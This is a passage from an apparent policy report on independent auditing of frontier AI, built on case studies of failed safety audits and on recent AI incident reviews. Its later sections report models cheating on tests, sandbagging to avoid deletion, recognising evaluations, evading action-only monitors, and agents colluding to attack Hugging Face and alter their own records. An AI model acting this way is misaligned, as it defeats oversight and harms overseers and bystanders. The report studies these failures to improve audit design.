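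The SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating several safety audits from 2016 and obtaining fraudulent certificates, while telling investors that 100 percent of its dams had been certified as stable. Vale paid $55.9 million to resolve the case (NYU SEED), without admitting or denying the charges (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety*, 2023).

No court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime. Agência Brasil (2026) reported in January that 15 people, including four from TÜV SÜD, could face a jury after hearings that run until May 2027. Engineers who certified the Brumadinho dam are also due to give evidence in Munich, according to *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026).

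If the prosecutors are right, better technical access would have made little difference, because the client could influence the conclusion. A binding minimum would have made that harder. Later in 2019, Brazil's mining agency set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for this type of analysis, so an engineer who calculates 1.09 no longer has to defend a personal judgment against a client who wants a signature. The equivalent in AI would be a limit on a dangerous capability, set before anyone knows the model's score.

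### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft makers do much of the government's checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role when the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. The arrangement gave the FAA far more engineers than it could have hired, but those engineers' careers depended on Boeing.

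The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had examined an earlier version of MCAS more closely than the final one. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a modest change to an existing system, one that would activate only in rare conditions. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, and it could then move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training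 pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

In 2019, a team of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions also found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, and that nobody had assessed the system as a whole.

Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA had some of the missing information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several of the authorized employees had known about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded reported undue pressure.

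In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because FAA officials also accepted too much risk when they had the evidence themselves. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before the new version was ready.

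Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in late 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

Frontier AI developers also change their products after assessing them, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would work only if developers had to report each major change to the auditor.

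### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is meant to make engineers argue that a system is safe instead of completing a checklist. They start with a claim, such as "the risk of a fire in flight is acceptably low." Then they list the ways a fire could start, explain what prevents each one, and cite evidence that the prevention works. The British government extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, wanted operators to demonstrate that they had controlled their major hazards, because following detailed rules had not been enough.

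On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defense company BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review what had gone wrong.

Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely escaped during refueling and reached an air duct that was very hot. The duct and the refueling equipment had been on the aircraft for decades. He found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

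Instead, the work had become a paperwork exercise. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they looked for documents to support that belief. BAE Systems left some 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not check the work properly. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved the work when it should have refused.

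Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind the writers of their purpose. He wanted them to be short enough for the people who operate the equipment to use, and he wanted those people to write them instead of outside contractors. Outsiders can challenge an argument, but engineers who work with a machine every day are more likely to know its faults, so using more outsiders does not always improve safety.

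Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for confirming evidence, and that analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

Both criticisms apply to AI. A developer's safety case could be long, well organized and wrong, and an auditor who checked only that every claim had a citation would miss the error. Auditors could do better by listing every hazard the company has not resolved and asking what result would have led it to conclude that the model was too dangerous. If nobody at the company can answer, the safety case was probably written to support a decision already made.

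### Nuclear inspectors and peer review

American nuclear plants undergo two kinds of continuing outside scrutiny, both developed largely in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1978 and greatly expanded the program after the accident. Each site normally has at least two. They watch the control room, inspect safety equipment, follow repairs and check whether the plant is complying with its license. Specialists visit to examine subjects such as fire protection and radiation. Residents have free access to the plant, and federal rules forbid its employees to warn one another that an inspector is coming. PIP's employees, by contrast, knew of each visit in advance and could hide the gel. Residents must move to another site after about seven years so that they do not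 grow too close to the people they inspect.

The industry runs the other system itself. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people at work and compares their work with that of the best plants in the country, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO gives each plant a confidential score from 1 to 5. It shares the results with the other companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

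Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, but it also means the public has to trust INPO. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained that utilities took these reviews seriously because a major accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. Rees also described the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did little until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's senior managers were responsible, and its two top executives soon left.

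Reactor performance improved after 1979. Reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. Inspectors and peer reviewers probably contributed, but operators also gained experience and replaced equipment, and ownership changed. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate, and by some measures improved, when utilities sold reactors to independent power companies. Owners who earn money only when a reactor is running have a financial reason to avoid breakdowns, even without inspections.

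No American power reactor has melted down in the more than four decades since Three Mile Island, but this record can't establish that the industry meets the NRC's target of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time. If the true chance of serious core damage were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, there would still be a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of seeing no such accident. Regulators therefore have to rely on engineering analysis and on smaller failures that happen more often.

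In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about one centimeter thick was holding back the pressurized water. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had seen signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognized how serious they were. The NRC had also let the plant run for several weeks past a proposed shutdown date, and the agency's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had influenced that decision.

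Resident inspectors can therefore miss a danger on site. They still had a much better chance of finding it than TÜV Rheinland's auditors, who visited PIP less than once a year and always by appointment. The closest AI equivalent of a resident inspector is an embedded evaluator. Peer review would be harder to copy, because AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, while most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could share what they learned with little competitive risk.

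### The audits nobody investigates

These cases don't show how often audits fail, and a list of disasters makes auditing look worse than it is. Investigators study dams that collapse, but nobody holds an inquiry when a dam stays up because an auditor refused to sign. The FAA also relied on delegated checks for many aircraft that have flown safely for decades.

It could also make auditing look better, because a bad audit attracts no attention unless the product fails. In Brazil, for example, auditors had declined to certify more than a dozen of Vale's other dams and dikes by the March 2019 deadline for new stability certificates, two months after the collapse. Some of the earlier certificates had probably been too generous. But auditors had also become more cautious, and Vale had begun to use stricter criteria, so the refusals do not prove that all of those structures had been dangerous.

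A regulator could get a fairer estimate of how often audits fail by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of them, including audits nobody has reason to doubt. Without such a sample, the cases are better evidence of how audits fail than of how often they do.

| Case | What the outside or delegated checker examined | What failed | Design lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | The quality system, on announced visits | Nobody compared gel purchases with production or tested the implants | Visit unannounced, test the product and check records against outside sources |
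| Brumadinho dam | Calculations of the dam's stability | Engineers certified a low factor of safety, allegedly under pressure from the client | Fix the minimum in advance and limit the client's power to replace an auditor who refuses |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Parts of the design, mostly through Boeing's own employees | Key officials did not know that MCAS had become more powerful | Reassess after major changes, and protect delegated checkers who report bad news |
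| Nimrod | A safety case, with an independent adviser | The authors assumed that the aircraft was safe and left many hazards open | Look for evidence of danger, and report every unresolved hazard |
| US nuclear plants | Daily operations and equipment (NRC); working practices compared with the best plants (INPO) | At Davis-Besse, inspectors saw signs of corrosion but did not grasp their importance | Combine continuous access with expertise and a regulator willing to shut a plant down |

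## Can auditors test for catastrophic risk, and what access do they need?

An auditor at Poly Implant Prothèse could have taken an implant off the shelf and sent the gel to a laboratory. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. Auditors can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, or that a company's argument for its safety depends on weak evidence. Showing that a model is safe is far harder, and how close auditors can get depends on the quality of the tests and how much the developer lets them see.

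### Six kinds of evidence

If a standard required a conclusion about the model itself, auditors would have six main kinds of evidence to work with.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can do a dangerous task | The model could do more with better tools, more attempts or further training |
| Tests of behavior | The model misbehaves in a particular situation | It would misbehave in a situation nobody tried, or when it does not suspect a test |
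| Safeguard tests | Testers can get past a filter or monitor | A more skilled or patient attacker would succeed where the testers failed |
| Security reviews | An intruder could steal or alter the model by a known route | Undiscovered flaws, or a dishonest employee |
| Company records | What staff tested, knew and decided, and when | Events that nobody recorded, or recorded wrongly |
| Interviews | How staff work in practice, and where they disagree | Mistakes that everyone shares, or facts that people conceal |

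In tests and security reviews, finding a problem is generally stronger evidence than finding none. A model that fails a hazardous task may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions.

High scores need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. A configuration error made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve, and a model taking that test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

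*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model's reasoning suggests about simulation. A developer might otherwise dismiss the behavior on the ground that the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during another of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the test in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

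Company records can be hard to search because there are so many of them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote during a task, for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found three break-ins to real systems. The search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Staff discovered the missed batch in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

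### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 times to get past a safeguard and never succeeds. If the safeguard's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it holds *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 attempts, the upper bound is therefore about 0.3 percent.

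A thousand clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million such requests would produce 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, an auditor would need three million clean runs. If each attempt had a 0.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

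The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. If the 1,000 runs consist of 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and repetitions of a scenario nearly always give the same result, the auditor effectively has about 50 trials and a bound of about 6 percent.

The bound on the failure rate also depends on the trials resembling real use. Attackers deliberately look for requests that cause failures and share the ones they find. Customers connect the model to tools that the testers never had, and the developer may update the software around it a week after the test. The failure rate in use can therefore be well above the bound.

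Auditors cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe. The calculation applies to steps that could lead to one, such as a filter letting through a request about a pathogen, and someone still has to argue from those steps to the overall risk.

### Weak effort and models that recognize tests

In the invented weapons test, the same model scored 18 percent with one attempt and no tools, and 41 percent with more help. Training it further on similar problems might raise the score again. An auditor who wants to rule out a capability therefore has to try about as hard as a well-funded attacker.

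The model may also underperform on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

A model can adjust its behavior in this way only if it suspects a test, and models have become good at recognizing tests. IAPS reports that in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for the previous Claude model. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so an auditor who looked for written remarks such as "this seems to be a test" would have missed nearly all of it.

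In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If such a model recognizes 80 percent of tests, only about 200 of the 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the auditor would not know which 200. The upper bound then rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

Nobody has shown that current models are this bad, and the main open question is how much test awareness changes their behavior. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of behavior, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimated how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.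 The objection is fair, because an auditor can work with a model that knows it is in a test if it behaves the same way outside one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common, and hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

The institute's latest results make the problem look more urgent. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might become harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster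 than they had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, one pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down its working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The outlet also describes an experiment in which researchers told models to try to leave a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Without raising an alarm, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. The developer's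 safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

The models in these tests were following instructions, so the results do not show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. The results still matter to auditors, who rely heavily on what models write while they work. If a model can do more without writing, auditors will learn less from its transcripts about why it acted.

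### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered eight routes to such an outcome, including hidden weaknesses in computer code and sabotage of safety research. Its argument depended on four general claims:

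- Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
- Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- Its limited ability to plan and reason out of sight would make serious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring.

METR spent about three weeks reviewing this report. It had examined an earlier report of this kind in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This time, a small team read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft of the company's internal stress-testing review. Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions, and METR also used results from its own tests of the model.

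In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals, because the model could probably recognize Anthropic's scenarios as artificial. Anthropic had also not specified what kind or amount of misbehavior would count against its conclusion. METR knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10 percent of runs.

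METR's other main objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities, for which Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. A procedural auditor could have recorded the survey and its result of zero out of 16 without examining the follow-up.

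Confidential access changed several of METR's judgments. For example, METR learned that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of Anthropic's training tasks. Anthropic's staff had checked those tasks by hand, which reassured METR considerably. Anthropic also disclosed that a test of covert sabotage had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

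Some questions stayed open because the evidence did not exist. For example, METR recommended training the model to conceal its reasoning and measuring how well it could do so, but nobody had done this. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who had to report before release would not have that evidence.

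Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor criticisms, which it lists in an appendix to the later version of the review. The review evidently improved the report. METR (2026) advises readers to consult its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR ended up rewording one minor criticism to reveal less about how the model had changed since its predecessor.

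### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's second case began with an incident rather than a company's argument. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, so that the agents could trick it, and less at stealing the answers.

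Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received the agents' messages and transcripts, including the raw reasoning that OpenAI normally keeps private. OpenAI supplied the computing power they needed.

On the first two visits, METR's team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result.

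The team then checked whether its transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that it had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages and a bit over 90 percent of the activity. Financial auditors use similar checks to look for missing transactions. But with a sample this small, up to 3 percent could still be missing under the 3/*n* rule, even if the team had traced all 100 messages.

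Several things remained beyond its reach:

- The team could not question or rerun the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- Agents had altered parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
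- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One initially missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed.

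OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned remedies were adequate, or what the agents did after July 13, when they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

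OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the published excerpts of raw reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also acknowledged that its team knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its findings.

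### Access by degree

Researchers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines these terms by how much of the model an evaluator can inspect.

With black-box access, auditors send requests to the model and read its answers. They can run capability tests and try to get past the safeguards. They can learn more if the developer also provides a version without filters. But they cannot tell whether a model behaved well because of its training or because it detected the test.

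Grey-box access also lets auditors see part of the model's workings, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates). With this access, an auditor might find that a model refused a dangerous request but came very close to answering it.

With white-box access, auditors can examine the complete model and its training data. They can train a copy further to look for hidden abilities, or search the model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test, suppress those signs, and see whether its behavior changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators will need this access to make rigorous claims about loss of control. Apollo evaluates models for deception and would benefit from such access, but METR's complaints about Anthropic's evidence support its argument, since further training was one of the methods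 METR found missing. Even full access will not settle whether a model poses a loss-of-control risk, because researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights.

Hurel and colleagues count development documents as white-box access, but an auditor may get company records without access to the model, or the reverse. At OpenAI, METR read the agents' private reasoning and interviewed staff but could not query the main model. In the sabotage review, METR could test Opus 4.6 and read confidential documents, but its list of evidence includes no examination of the model's internals by METR.

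A standard should therefore tie access to the conclusion the auditor must reach. To confirm a reported test score, an auditor needs the same model version, questions and settings as the original test. To rule out a hidden ability, the auditor may need to train the model further. To find out whether executives ignored a warning, the auditor needs emails and interviews, not the model's weights. The AI Assurance Levels combine these kinds of access into packages. This is convenient, but a package may give an auditor more access than one task needs and less than another does.

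### The security objection

Developers have good security reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and each additional person with access is another target for spies and criminals. Hurel and colleagues write that developers restrict access because of such worries, and that evaluators lack information they need.

A May 2026 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, sorts the dangers of granting access into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised login credentials, and persistent access. A matrix in the report rates how severe each danger is for six types of access, from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure.

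The paper assigns each technical, procedural or contractual remedy to the developer, the evaluator or both. The remedies follow established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that an intruder will get in. An auditor repeating the weapons test might get an account that can query only one version of the model and expires after two weeks. The developer would record how the auditor used the account, and the auditor would have to protect the login.

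Google supported the project, and the workshops behind it included staff from AI developers, so the participants probably had a clearer view of the dangers to developers than of what auditors miss when they lack access. The paper also calls its severity ratings indicative and does not cover government regulators. Still, the approach replaces a yes-or-no argument about access with a series of smaller decisions. For instance, an auditor seldom needs to take away a copy of the weights when the developer can run the auditor's experiments on its own computers. But the auditor must then trust those computers or find a way to confirm that they are running the right model.

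Brundage and colleagues suggest similar protections. A few members of the audit team could see highly sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize or analyze it for the auditor. METR's experience with its analysis agents is a reason for caution about relying on AI summaries, because an auditor who cannot see the original cannot catch the summarizer's mistakes.

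Outside testers may also fail to contain the model, a danger that none of RUSI's seven headings obviously covers. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. An auditor who tests a dangerous model needs to be able to contain it, and developers can reasonably ask for proof of that before they agree to the test.

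### Repeating tests under Illinois-style limits

An Illinois developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. METR's work suggests that having to work on site is not a serious obstacle. METR did a very large analysis at OpenAI's offices, and the same arrangement would suit an auditor who wanted to rerun a weapons test.

Limits on notes and copies cause more trouble, because a second auditor cannot check a test without its questions, settings and results. The developer could keep the full working papers locked in its own offices, while the auditor took away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone later changed a file, the code would no longer match, which would reveal the tampering without exposing any secrets. The hash would not stop the developer from destroying the files.

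If auditors run private test questions on a developer's computers, the developer could keep the questions and train its next model on them. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some of its own tests and never use them to improve its models, and an auditor's questions need at least that much protection. A contract could forbid the developer to record the questions, but it would be hard to enforce without technical controls.

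So the Illinois limits allow auditors to repeat a developer's tests, but the access clause does not guarantee that they can, because it grants access to "materials" and does not mention use of the model. An audit standard could make up for much of this by requiring auditors to repeat a sample of the important tests before giving reasonable assurance about them. If a developer refused, the auditor would report that it had been unable to confirm the developer's results.

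## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditors?

The Illinois Act lets the developer choose the auditor, pay the fee and hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor that reports a developer's refusal to allow a test is therefore criticizing a client that can replace it. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still guess that a favorable result makes it more likely to be rehired.

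Companies hire their own auditors in almost every industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no audit market that works differently. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

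An AI auditor may risk losing access as well as its fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that could end that cooperation.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her co-authors ran the best available test of a remedy, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in each factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

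The state had strict rules for these auditors, but almost nobody checked their work. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could bar them for inaccurate reports. Factories under this system paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

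The study covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
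- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56 percent of the repeat readings were. So auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. They also tended to choose numbers just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

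The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the new system.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or by 0.11 to 0.14 with the most extreme readings capped. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly, probably because accurate audits gave mainly the worst polluters reason to fear penalties. The board threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent over.

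Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could go on inventing readings, and factories that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones even if a central fund paid. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

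### From 473 factories to a few developers

Random assignment could work even with very few auditors, because a reputation for leniency would no longer win clients. Other parts of the Gujarat system would work less well in a small market. If there were five developers, repeating 20 percent of the audits would mean repeating one a year, so a supervisor would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every audit. The threat to bar a bad auditor was more credible in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the study. If only four firms could audit a frontier developer, officials might hesitate to bar one.

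Auditors of frontier developers would also need longer to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to get to know a client, as accountants do with a client's books. A three-year term might suit an AI developer.

The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second AI auditor could similarly repeat a capability test, but two careful auditors might disagree about whether a safety chief has real authority to stop a release. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work only for the repeatable parts of the audit, and it might lead them to neglect the rest.

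A developer could also reward an assigned auditor in other ways, such as early access to models, research grants or a separate testing contract. Assigning auditors would do little to make them independent of developers unless the rules also banned these rewards.

The small market might help by making auditors care more about their reputations. Duflo and colleagues expect this effect when a few firms dominate, but they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

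### Who could audit a frontier developer today?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Four kinds of organization could plausibly do the audits, but each lacks something important.

Accounting firms have large staffs, long experience of testing internal controls and professional rules on independence. But in their first audits of online platforms in Europe, they often confirmed that a feature existed without establishing that it worked. They would also have to hire or borrow experts to judge a test of a model's weapons-related capabilities. Some also do business with developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give about 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. A reseller earns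 money when the developer's product sells, which looks much like the financial interest that Illinois forbids auditors to have.

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models much better, but they are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. Each concentrates on a few dangers, such as deception for Apollo, so an audit covering everything from biological weapons to corporate governance would probably need several of them working together. They also depend on developers for access.

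Small organizations may struggle to protect what developers give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used a stolen METR access key for three weeks before METR disclosed the theft on August 31. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information.

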